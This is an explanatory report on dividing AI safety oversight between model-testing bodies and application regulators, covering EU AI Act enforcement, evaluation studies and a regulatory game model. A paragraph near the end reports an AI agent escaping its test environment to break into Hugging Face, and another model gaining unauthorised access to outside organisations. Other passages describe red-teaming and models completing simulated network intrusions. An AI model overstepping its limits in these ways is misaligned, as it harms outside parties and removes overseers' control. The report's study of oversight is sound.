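# How AI safety evaluation is divided between bodies that test models and bodies that assess applications

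## Models, applications and the bodies that assess them

A general-purpose AI model is a trained model that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. An application, which EU law calls an AI system, is a product or service that a company has built around a model. A small number of developers make the most capable models, while many thousands of products run on them. Governments that want to check AI for safety therefore have both models and products to examine. Some have divided the work between one central body, which tests the models, and national, regional or sector authorities, which deal with the products.

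The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence written by a team that includes more than 100 independent experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model. GPT-5 processes text, images and audio. ChatGPT is an application in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other software for the public to use.

### From one model to three products

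Suppose a company trains a model. It collects and cleans a huge number of examples from the internet, then spends weeks or months on pre-training, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips to process the data and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that set the strength of each connection inside it). In post-training, the company trains the model further on chosen examples, rewards good outputs, penalises bad ones, and runs tests between rounds. It then has the final weights and a design for computing with them, but an ordinary member of the public can't use these yet.

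The company then sells access through an API (application programming interface). A customer's software sends a request to the company's servers, where the model produces an output, and the customer pays for the use without receiving the weights. Some developers instead publish their weights for anyone to download, and cannot recall them afterwards.

Three products might run on the same weights: the model company's own chatbot, a recruitment-software firm's tool for screening CVs, and a health-technology firm's medical assistant for patients. The table shows what each maker might plausibly add.

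| | Chatbot | CV-screening tool | Medical assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Help with any ordinary request | Score each applicant against the job description | Ask about symptoms, then advise where to seek care |
| Data | Web pages found during the conversation | Job advertisements and CVs | Clinical guidelines, perhaps the patient's record |
| Tools | Web search, file handling | A link to the employer's applicant database | Appointment booking |
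| Filters | Blocks on harmful requests and replies | Removal of names and photographs | A block on prescribing, an alert for emergencies |
| Users | Anyone, for almost any purpose | Recruiters | Patients, most without medical training |

The instructions usually take the form of a system prompt, which the application's maker writes and the software places before each conversation. The software often supplies data by retrieval, which means it looks up relevant documents and passes them to the model along with the question. Tools allow the application to take actions as well as answer questions. With enough tools and some planning software, the application becomes an AI agent, which pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. The European Commission regards a typical agent as an AI system because it will usually have an interface.

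None of these additions changes the model's weights, which gives one way to draw the boundary. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found about twice as many definitions of "AI system" as of "AI model", and traced most of the official ones to the OECD, whose successive definitions had blurred the line between the two. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, while a system consists of one or more models, an interface, and the configuration that joins these to any other parts. Under these definitions, a stored system prompt and a retrieval database belong to the application, however much they influence the output. The proposal is clear enough to work with, although no regulator has to follow it.

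The boundary between model and application matters because it affects who is held responsible. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues describe, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because components of the application had elicited the output. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT raised a different problem. The country's data protection authority imposed the ban over personal data used to train the underlying model, and the service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. The data may have remained in the model, which a remedy aimed at the service could not change.

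The EU AI Act defines roles for the companies involved. The definitions here follow the European Commission's *Article 3* page as worded before the amendments of July 2026. A provider develops a model or an application, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A downstream provider builds an application on a model, usually another company's but sometimes its own. A deployer is an organisation that uses an application in its own work. In the example, the model company is the provider of both the model and the chatbot, the recruitment-software firm is a downstream provider, and an employer who buys the CV tool is a deployer. The job applicant has none of these roles, but *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) adds one for people in that position, the "affected entity".

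### What each kind of test can find

Model-level evaluation tests what a model can do and how it behaves, apart from any one product. In a capability test, evaluators give the model a task, often a dangerous one, and see whether it succeeds. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions given to every model so that their results can be compared, although developers can train models to do well on it, and the questions may already have appeared in a model's training data. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get the model to do what its developer has tried to prevent. Safeguard tests measure how well the developer's protections work. Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

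Classifications vary. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, puts red-teaming and uplift studies in a separate "contextual" group, because they test what people can do with a model and their results depend on the participants' skill. But government testers try to break through a model's safeguards whether or not anyone has built a product on it yet, so among public bodies, those that test models do most of the red-teaming.

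In a recent example, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, gave models initial access to simulated networks and measured how far they could carry an intrusion, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The institute warned that its evidence does not show how well models with such capabilities would perform against defended systems in real companies.

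Application-level assessment means judging whether a particular product is safe and lawful for its purpose, users and setting. Assessors test the product on its intended task, with the people who will use it, in their language and under the law that applies to them. Xia and colleagues give the example of a self-parking car. A good score for its object-recognition model does not make the car safe, because the car must also manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles.

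*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much can go wrong between model and user when people seek medical advice. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, which the researchers gave to 1,298 people in the UK. Some participants consulted one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Working alone from the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

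In the transcripts, participants often left out symptoms, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of conversations. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their answers. The usual tests would not have revealed these problems. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on matching exam questions while the people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did better than the human participants and were poor predictors of the participants' results. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may well ask better questions. The participants were also acting out a scenario with a general model, not using a purpose-built medical product, so the study measures the gap between a model's performance and its users' and does not assess any application now on sale.

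A trial in Kenya, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, comes closer to a full application-level assessment. In 16 primary care facilities, the researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use the electronic medical record with or without an AI assistant, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officers had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were somewhat lower with the assistant, but chance could account for the difference. The researchers judged that the assistant was safe and that any benefit was probably modest. Enrolment took nearly three months, and the trial covered one product in one country's clinics.

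Some questions can be answered only by testing the model, and others only by assessing the application. A model-level evaluation is needed to find out whether a model with its restrictions off can break into a company's network. Someone checking the CV tool would see only scores for job applicants and could pass it without learning whether the model has this capability, even though other customers use the same weights through other products. An assessment of the application is needed to find out whether a patient in Leeds who describes an emergency to the assistant will call the right number. In one conversation in the UK study, a model recommended both an incomplete US telephone number and Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number. Triple Zero is correct in Sydney, so an evaluator who does not know where the product is sold cannot mark that answer right or wrong.

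The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. Some researchers go further and doubt that safety can be a property of a model at all.

### Who tests, and who can give orders

Four kinds of public body share this work, in combinations that vary by country. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models, usually without the power to issue orders. A supervisor of models has legal authority over the companies that develop them. The main example is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models and some applications. A market surveillance authority is a national body in an EU country that checks products on the market and can restrict or withdraw them. A sector regulator oversees one field,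 such as medicines, finance or communications, and deals with AI in that field's products and services.

The AI safety institutes are recent. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to concentrate its work on the most advanced models. It renamed the group in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when it also held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes these three as technical government bodies that work only on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. Evaluation is their central activity, but they also do research, help to develop standards and cooperate with other governments and with industry. By October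 2024, however, only the UK had published significant work on concrete evaluations. In May 2024 ten countries and the EU agreed on an international network. The UK institute has since become the AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside a ministry, with more than 100 technical staff.

Araujo and colleagues argue that the lack of regulatory powers kept the institutes small and quick and spared them political trouble, and that sector agencies are better placed to handle AI's effects in their own fields. Without these powers, though, an institute tests what a developer agrees to show it. *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024) points out that an evaluator who can only send requests through an API learns less than one who can look inside the model or examine it before the developer's final adjustments.

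The UK institute receives models before release under voluntary arrangements and has no legal means of insisting on access. In September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it access. Later that month, Politico's sources claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from foreign testers until US authorities had examined them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). Neither company had responded to ITPro's request for confirmation when it published. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test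 latest AI models, minister says* (2026).

A public body can therefore have the power to test without the power to compel, or the reverse. Compelling a company can mean making it hand over information or access, or making it change, restrict or withdraw what it sells. The AI Office can demand information from model developers and impose sanctions. A sector regulator may be able to take a medical assistant off the market but have no right to see the model inside it, or no staff who could examine it. Public bodies can also exert informal pressure. Araujo and colleagues think that government status probably helped the institutes negotiate access, because a company's refusal may lead to stricter rules.

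Three things define a country's arrangement: who examines the model, who examines the application, and how findings pass between them. The third is easy to overlook. An institute may discover that a simple change of wording bypasses a model's safeguards. If the medical assistant relies on those safeguards, its regulator needs to know, but the finding may be commercially sensitive or bear on national security. In the other direction, a regulator that sees the assistant give dangerous advice has to find out whether the cause lies in the firm's own instructions and data or in the model. If it lies in the model, other products built on the same weights may have the same fault, and most of them will fall under other authorities.

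## Arguments for and against dividing the work

The simplest reason for having a single body examine a model is that a fault in the model can reach every product built on it. Safety engineers call it a common mode failure when several systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a design. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, ask what would happen if the booking systems for every form of transport went wrong together. Rail and aviation regulators would each see only the failures in their own sector. A body that tests the model might find such a fault before any product goes on sale, and the developer could then correct it once. Testing the model works less well for faults that depend on what a downstream provider has added, because they may not appear in the model on its own.

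Expertise and computing power are also scarce. Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and long tests of AI agents need a lot of computing power. Europe's medicines regulators are unlikely to each hire a team like the UK institute's. McDermid and colleagues note that sector regulators have neither the legal powers nor the capacity to consider risks outside their fields. But someone good at breaking a model's safeguards may know nothing about anaesthesia, so a central body still needs outside expertise whenever a test concerns medicine.

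The need for access to unreleased models is another reason to have few testers. A developer is more likely to give an unreleased model to one or two trusted bodies than to hundreds of authorities, any of which might leak it. Even trusted bodies may not get access, as the UK's institute found with Mythos 5.1. Early testing may also miss late changes. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company ran its evaluations on a near-final version, so even the developer's own results come from a slightly different model than the one it released.

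The argument for leaving applications to other authorities is that they know the users, the setting and the law. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it needs limits on the force it can use. In a factory the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, who need a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. An evaluator who doesn't know where the robot will be used would have to consider every possible use. Local knowledge is less useful, though, for working out whether a dangerous answer came from the model or from the product's own instructions.

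### How much testing a division saves

Having one body test models for every country could avoid repeated evaluations. Suppose that 27 countries use the same 1,000 applications, which run on 5 models. One authority assesses each application on behalf of all the countries, so there are 1,000 application assessments however model testing is arranged. If every country also tests every model itself, there are 5 × 27 = 135 model evaluations, compared with 5 if one body tests the models for everyone.

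This assumes that a model's results carry over to the products built on it. Suppose instead that further training or unusual tools change the model's behaviour so much in 100 of the applications that the original results no longer apply, and each of the 100 needs one more evaluation. The total is then 235 evaluations without a central body and 105 with one. Dividing the work still avoids 130 evaluations, but if the central body does the extra 100, its workload is 21 times what it planned. If it doesn't, they fall to authorities that may lack the staff.

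Repeated testing also has some value, because if a single body tests each model only once, any mistake it makes carries over to all 27 countries.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

How far a model's test results apply to the applications built on it depends on whether safety is a property of the model itself. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, it isn't. In their view, a question about safety is meaningful only if it specifies who is using the AI and where.

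Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the web page or attachment, which the model has no access to. To stop the model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. They make the same point about disinformation, because a propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They conclude that most defences against misuse have to be outside the model.

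The essay's argument is narrower than its title suggests. It is mainly about misuse, and the essay says it applies less strongly to bias and accidents. The essay accepts that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them. It also says that studying models makes sense where people rely too heavily on flawed medical or legal advice. It supports keeping red-teaming, but as early warning of what attackers can do, such as using AI to automate a whole cyberattack. The UK institute's tests on simulated networks provide roughly this kind of warning.

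In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the application or its setting. He argued that choosing between them takes skill, and that blanket statements that exclude either don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed exceptions, so the two sides differ mostly over how many there are and how much they matter.

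Later experiments give O'Keefe's side some support. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes removing material related to biological threats from a model's training data so that the model never learned it. According to Christ Church, Oxford, the filtered model resisted attempts to teach it the subject from up to 25,000 papers. But it could use dangerous information supplied with a request, for example through a search tool, so the application still mattered.

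Anthropic tried a different method that confines dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses) to a part of the model that the developer can remove. Removing that part did not make the model worse at other things, and an attacker could not easily restore the knowledge by retraining the model. The largest model in the experiment had 5 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

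*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that model providers verify who their users are and release dual-use outputs only to verified users, which would give safeguards some of the context they lack. A verified virologist could then get an answer that the provider would refuse to give an unverified user. The control would operate through the user's account, so testing the model's weights would not show whether it worked.

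It is hard to test a model entirely apart from a system. *AI as systems, not just models* points out that a model produces nothing until someone gives it a prompt and a configuration. xAI adds a fixed safety prompt and input filters to the version of Grok 4 Fast that it sells through its API, so downstream providers who buy access get these additions along with the model, and evaluators who test through the API test them too. In a post that the Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard summarised, Jeffrey Snover went further and objected to treating AI as a system at all when it is only one component of a system.

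### Which body suits which risk

Weapons knowledge is the clearest case for model-level evaluation. An attacker can choose whichever product has the weakest controls, so inspecting products one at a time is a poor defence. Narayanan and Kapoor objected in 2024 that information about pathogens was already on the internet, and that the real difficulties for an attacker were obtaining materials, growing the organism and spreading it. By 2025 some developers were more worried. *Deep Ignorance* quotes Anthropic as saying that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to develop such weapons.

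The argument for assessing applications is stronger when the concern is biased hiring. A model-level evaluation can show that a model scores identical CVs differently when the names change. But whether anyone misses out on a job as a result depends on the data the hiring tool uses, whether it removes names first, what recruiters do with the scores, and which country's discrimination law applies.

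A wrong dosage could come from the model or the application. If the model has learned an incorrect dose, every medical product built on it may repeat the error, and testing the model is an efficient way to detect it. But the model can account for a patient's kidney disease only if the application asks about it or retrieves the record, and a pharmacist may catch a wrong dose before it does harm. The decision to allow the product on the market therefore has to rest on an assessment of the whole application.

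Fraud doesn't fit well under either kind of body, because a country could test every model and application thoroughly and still do little to prevent it. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the best defences against phishing are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

### Inferring a product's behaviour from its model

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the case against relying on model tests more formally. Their subject is alignment, which roughly means whether an AI behaves as people intend. They write a product's behaviour as

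B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, S is what surrounds them (the prompt, memory, retrieval, interface and tools), and C is the setting, including the users, the task and any human supervision. Someone who examines M alone cannot work out B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference, and in real products neither is usually true.

One argument for assessing applications as well as models uses the example of two clinical products with identical weights. One product passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Testing the weights can't distinguish the two products. The reasoning is sound, but it shows only that the weights don't fully determine how a product behaves. They may still make some behaviour much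 more likely, and only experiments can establish how much.

The paper reports two pieces of evidence. In the first, trained coders from outside the research team read the documentation of 16 benchmarks and scored each from 0 to 2 on eight aspects of how an AI deals with its users. The coders agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.87. None of the benchmarks measured whether a model helps people check its answers, for example by citing sources or admitting uncertainty. Only one gave even partial credit for letting users influence how the model reaches an answer.

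The researchers then put 15 medical, legal and technical questions to three models under four system prompts, producing 180 transcripts. One prompt was plain, and the other three contained instructions to ask for clarification, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to help the user verify the answer. The coders did not know which prompt had been used for each transcript. On questions that left out necessary details, the verification prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score for helping users check answers from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four prompts. Llama 4 Scout scored 1.25 with the plain prompt and 0.50 with the verification prompt.

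These results pose a problem for both model testers and application assessors. An evaluator who tests Claude with a plain prompt will underrate a product that uses a better prompt. If a product's maker switches from Claude to GPT-4o, an assessor who approved the Claude version can't assume that the same instructions will still work.

These results provide little evidence about the most dangerous capabilities, however. None of the 16 benchmarks tests whether a model can help to build a weapon or break into a network, which are among the main concerns of AI safety institutes. The experiment involved no real users and no products on sale. The coders scored the transcripts on only three of the eight aspects, and each average above is based on 12 transcripts.

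Vishwarupe and colleagues also consider the objection that model tests are the only kind researchers can run cheaply on every model and compare. They accept that comparison is important, but think current practice often puts it ahead of measuring the right thing. They suggest testing all models under the same few fixed prompts, and reporting each score together with the prompt, tools, users and setting it applies to. An assessor could then see how far the test conditions differed from the product's, though this wouldn't replace an assessment of the product.

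### When a rule for applications lowers safety

Dividing the work also affects what companies choose to do. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study this with a game, a mathematical model of decisions that depend on one another.

The players are a regulator, a model provider and a downstream provider. The regulator moves first and sets a minimum level of safety for the model, the application or both. The two companies then agree how to share the revenue. Next, the model provider raises the technology's safety to some level, s₀, and the downstream provider raises it to a final level, s₁. If either company withdraws, both earn nothing.

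In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the model provider's share of the revenue is δ, the payoffs are:

- model provider: δs₁ − s₀²
- downstream provider: (1 − δ)s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)²

Without a rule, the downstream provider adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it earns. If δ is the model provider's share of the revenue, this happens at (1 − δ)/2. The model provider can predict this and adds δ/2, so the total is 0.50 however they split the revenue. If they split it equally, each adds 0.25 and makes a profit of 0.50 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

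If the regulator requires applications to reach 0.40 but sets no requirement for models, final safety can drop from 0.50 to 0.40. The model provider can add no safety and rely on the downstream provider, which the law requires to reach 0.40. The downstream provider still earns 0.50 × 0.40 − 0.40² = 0.04, so it stays in business. The model provider earns 0.20 without spending anything on safety, more than the 0.1875 it earns without the rule.

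| Rule (revenue split equally) | Model provider adds | Downstream provider adds | Final safety | Model provider earns | Downstream provider earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Applications must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Models must reach 0.50, applications 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With an equal split, the rule backfires only if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.50. Below 0.375, the model provider does better by investing as before, and at 0.50 or above, the rule can't push safety below its original level. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some minimum for applications just below the unregulated level will backfire whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. The effect may be tiny, as in their example, where the companies renegotiate their shares after the regulator sets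 a minimum of 0.49 and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

They do not find the same problem when the regulator sets a minimum for models alone. In one of their examples, with three downstream providers, such a rule slightly improves safety in all three products. Rules for both companies can improve safety further and leave both companies richer, as the last row of the table shows. Each company would like the other to invest more but cannot trust it to keep a promise to do so, so both can gain when the law requires the investment.

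The game is not based on data from real companies. It assumes that regulators can measure safety and enforce the minimum perfectly, and its simple version also assumes that customers pay more for safer products. It treats safety as a single quantity that the downstream provider can add to, but a firm that sells CV-screening software can't remove weapons knowledge from another developer's model weights. The game is still useful as a warning about incentives. A country that tests models only by voluntary agreement and sets weak legal requirements for applications would come close to the arrangement that backfires.

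### Passing evidence from evaluators to regulators

McDermid and colleagues would keep the bodies separate but connect their evidence through a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Regulators in fields such as aviation already use safety cases to approve products. McDermid and colleagues propose building the safety case for an AI product from four linked arguments. One covers ethics, including the trade-offs between safety, privacy and fairness. The others cover the whole product in its setting, the model as adapted for its purpose, and the underlying general-purpose model. The argument about the general-purpose model draws on capability tests and red-teaming.

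The maker of the medical assistant might claim that the product is safe partly because its model seldom invents drug names. The medicines regulator could then consult the model evaluator's evidence for that claim instead of repeating the tests. McDermid and colleagues want national AI regulators to supply knowledge to sector regulators in this way and to handle risks that cut across sectors. Sector regulators would in turn report problems that seemed to extend beyond their own field.

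General findings about a model have to be restated for a particular application before a sector regulator can use them. Engineers often look for hazards by working through a list of ways a system might depart from what its designers intended, such as doing too much of something or not doing it at all. McDermid and colleagues think model evaluators could supply similar lists for AI. One entry might be that a model performs badly in conditions unlike those of its training. For a self-driving car trained in France, the question would be whether German road signs look different, or are a different size and so come into view too late.

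The proposal is at an early stage and leaves much of the translation to further research. Engineers do most of this work by hand, which would be far too slow for the number of AI products and the speed at which they change. The standards are also far apart. A safety-critical industry may aim for at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, while attempts to bypass models' safeguards succeeded tens of percent of the time in the evaluations that McDermid and colleagues reviewed. Whether such a model is acceptable in a given product depends on what else stands between its output and the user.

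### Risks that fall between the two sides

The main objection to any division is that nobody will be responsible for some risks. Suppose a medicines regulator approves a medical assistant that runs on one version of a model, and an evaluator later tests a new version and finds nothing wrong. The model provider then replaces the old version with the new one, and the assistant stops following its instruction to ask patients what other medicines they take. Both bodies have done their work properly, but patients are now using an assistant that nobody has tested with the new version. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people keep treating safety as a property of models because that would make responsibility easy to assign. They admit that otherwise the question of who should answer for misuse becomes "extremely messy".

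McDermid and colleagues propose a duty to share findings, which would help with faults that someone has noticed. But a sector regulator would have to recognise that an odd failure in one product might affect others, which is difficult when it sees only its own field. Legal requirements for both companies, as in the game, would stop either from leaving all the work to the other, though each could still meet its own requirement without anyone testing the two parts together. Narayanan and Kapoor would require whoever hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. A host can see patterns across many customers that no single product's regulator could, but it could not detect misuse by a criminal who downloads the weights and runs them privately.

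Another option is to give all the work to one body, where one manager could be responsible for both the model and the product. The dispute over centralising EU oversight and the proposals for an international evaluator are partly about how far to go in that direction. But model providers and their customers would still be separate companies, and a provider would often not know what its customers had built. The body would also need people who understood hospitals, banks and employment law in each country, so it would probably end up with national and sector departments that had to pass findings to one another.

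## European Union: applications built on another company's model

The EU AI Act writes this division into law. Under the version that took effect on 27 July 2026, only the European Commission can enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models. It must entrust this work to its AI Office, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*. National authorities supervise most applications that one company has built on another company's model, while the AI Office now supervises most applications whose maker also developed the model.

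The Act's preamble justifies central supervision of models as the best use of expertise at EU level (reproduced in DATUREX, *Recital 162*). *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, notes that researchers still see national enforcement as the dominant part of the system and that its quality may vary from country to country.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, give certain information to authorities and downstream providers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models have further duties because of systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from those models' capabilities. They must evaluate the models, attack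 them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against cyberattacks, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed a voluntary code of practice, which is one way to show that they comply.

The rules for models took effect well before most of the rules for applications. Model providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

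The duties for high-risk systems, which are applications put to uses that the Act lists as risky, were due to start in August 2026. Lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most such systems and to 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Until then, national authorities can use the Act against a hiring tool mainly if it breaks one of its bans or transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI.

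### What the AI Office can demand from a model provider

Since 2025, the AI Office has held technical compliance dialogues with providers of the most advanced models. The European Commission calls these dialogues its first choice and reserves its formal powers for cases they do not settle. *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the Act set out those powers.

The Commission can request the documentation that a provider must keep and any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. A provider that does not comply, or that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine.

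If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It must first consult the AI Board, on which each member state has one representative. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports enforcement.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* lets the European Commission require a provider to give evaluators not only API access but also access to the source code, the weights and the machines that run the model, up to everything that the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record the evaluators' work, because the provider might otherwise learn their questions and train its next model on them.

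The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. These checks protect the evaluation's independence but may leave few candidates, because many people who know how to test the most advanced models have worked with the companies that make them.

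When an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce that risk. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, where there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, including a ban on releasing the model, before it opens formal proceedings. Withdrawal would be a drastic remedy for a fault in one product, because every other application in the EU that runs on the model would lose it too.

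The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

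### The first requests for information

Before August 2026, the AI Office depended on what companies were willing to tell it. In March, one of its officials said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but that larger ones were hesitant, even about the training data summary that the Act requires (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

The office used its new power within a month of getting it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the first use in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get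 information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that the Commission had already sent requests to more than 30 companies, so the date of 29 August given in a legal commentary on Mondaq is too late.

The companies had to reply to the requests, although there was also some confusion about this. According to Mätzler, the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for applications the AI Office supervises directly, a company may ignore a "simple" request but risks a fine if it sends a misleading reply. The rules for models have no separate category of "simple" requests. Under Article 91, a model provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports that Virkkunen had already told a member of the European Parliament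 that requests would become mandatory in August.

Accounts of what the Commission asked also differ. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, external evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or taken part in the informal dialogues. Arab48, however, says the replies from more than 30 companies were about safety and security, and that some of the companies are Chinese.

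Two incidents in the summer of 2026 prompted the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covers these incidents. A request for information does not mean that a company has broken the law, and the Commission was still reviewing companies' replies on 11 October.

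### How information about a model reaches other companies and authorities

A company that builds an application on another company's model usually knows little about how the model was trained. Article 53 of the AI Act therefore requires the model provider to give it documentation on the model's capabilities and limits. The Act's annexes, as adopted in 2024, require this documentation to cover, among other things, the tasks the model is for, the form of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data.

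The annexes require fuller documentation for authorities than for downstream providers. Only the documentation for authorities must include any methods the model provider used to detect bias in the training data, which would also be useful to the maker of a hiring tool. Arab48 notes that the provider of an open-source model may be exempt from some documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. A firm that builds on such a model may therefore receive even less.

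A downstream provider that believes a model provider has broken the rules can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Article 89 (ai-act-law.eu) requires it to describe the facts, identify the rules concerned and explain why it thinks the model provider broke them. The AI Office promises confidentiality, but a small firm may still hesitate to complain about a supplier it cannot easily replace, since the supplier may guess who complained.

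National authorities can also ask the Commission to use its powers over a model provider when their own work requires it. Article 88 sets no deadline for the Commission to respond. The Act is more specific in two situations, which the Commission's *Article 75* page covers.

The first situation involves a general-purpose AI system, an application that people can use for many purposes. A Danish firm might build an office assistant on an American model, and employers might use it to rank job applicants. If the Danish authority has sufficient reason to think the assistant breaks the Act, it must cooperate with the AI Office on a compliance evaluation and inform the AI Board and the other market surveillance authorities. This rule applies only if employers and other deployers can use the system directly for at least one high-risk purpose. It wouldn't apply to a tool that only screens CVs, because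 that isn't a general-purpose system.

For a CV-screening tool, the relevant rule is Article 75(3), which applies when a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it could not get information about the underlying model, despite "all appropriate efforts". The authority can then send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must enforce access to the information and, within 30 days, supply whatever it considers relevant to whether the product complies. The national authority must keep the information confidential.

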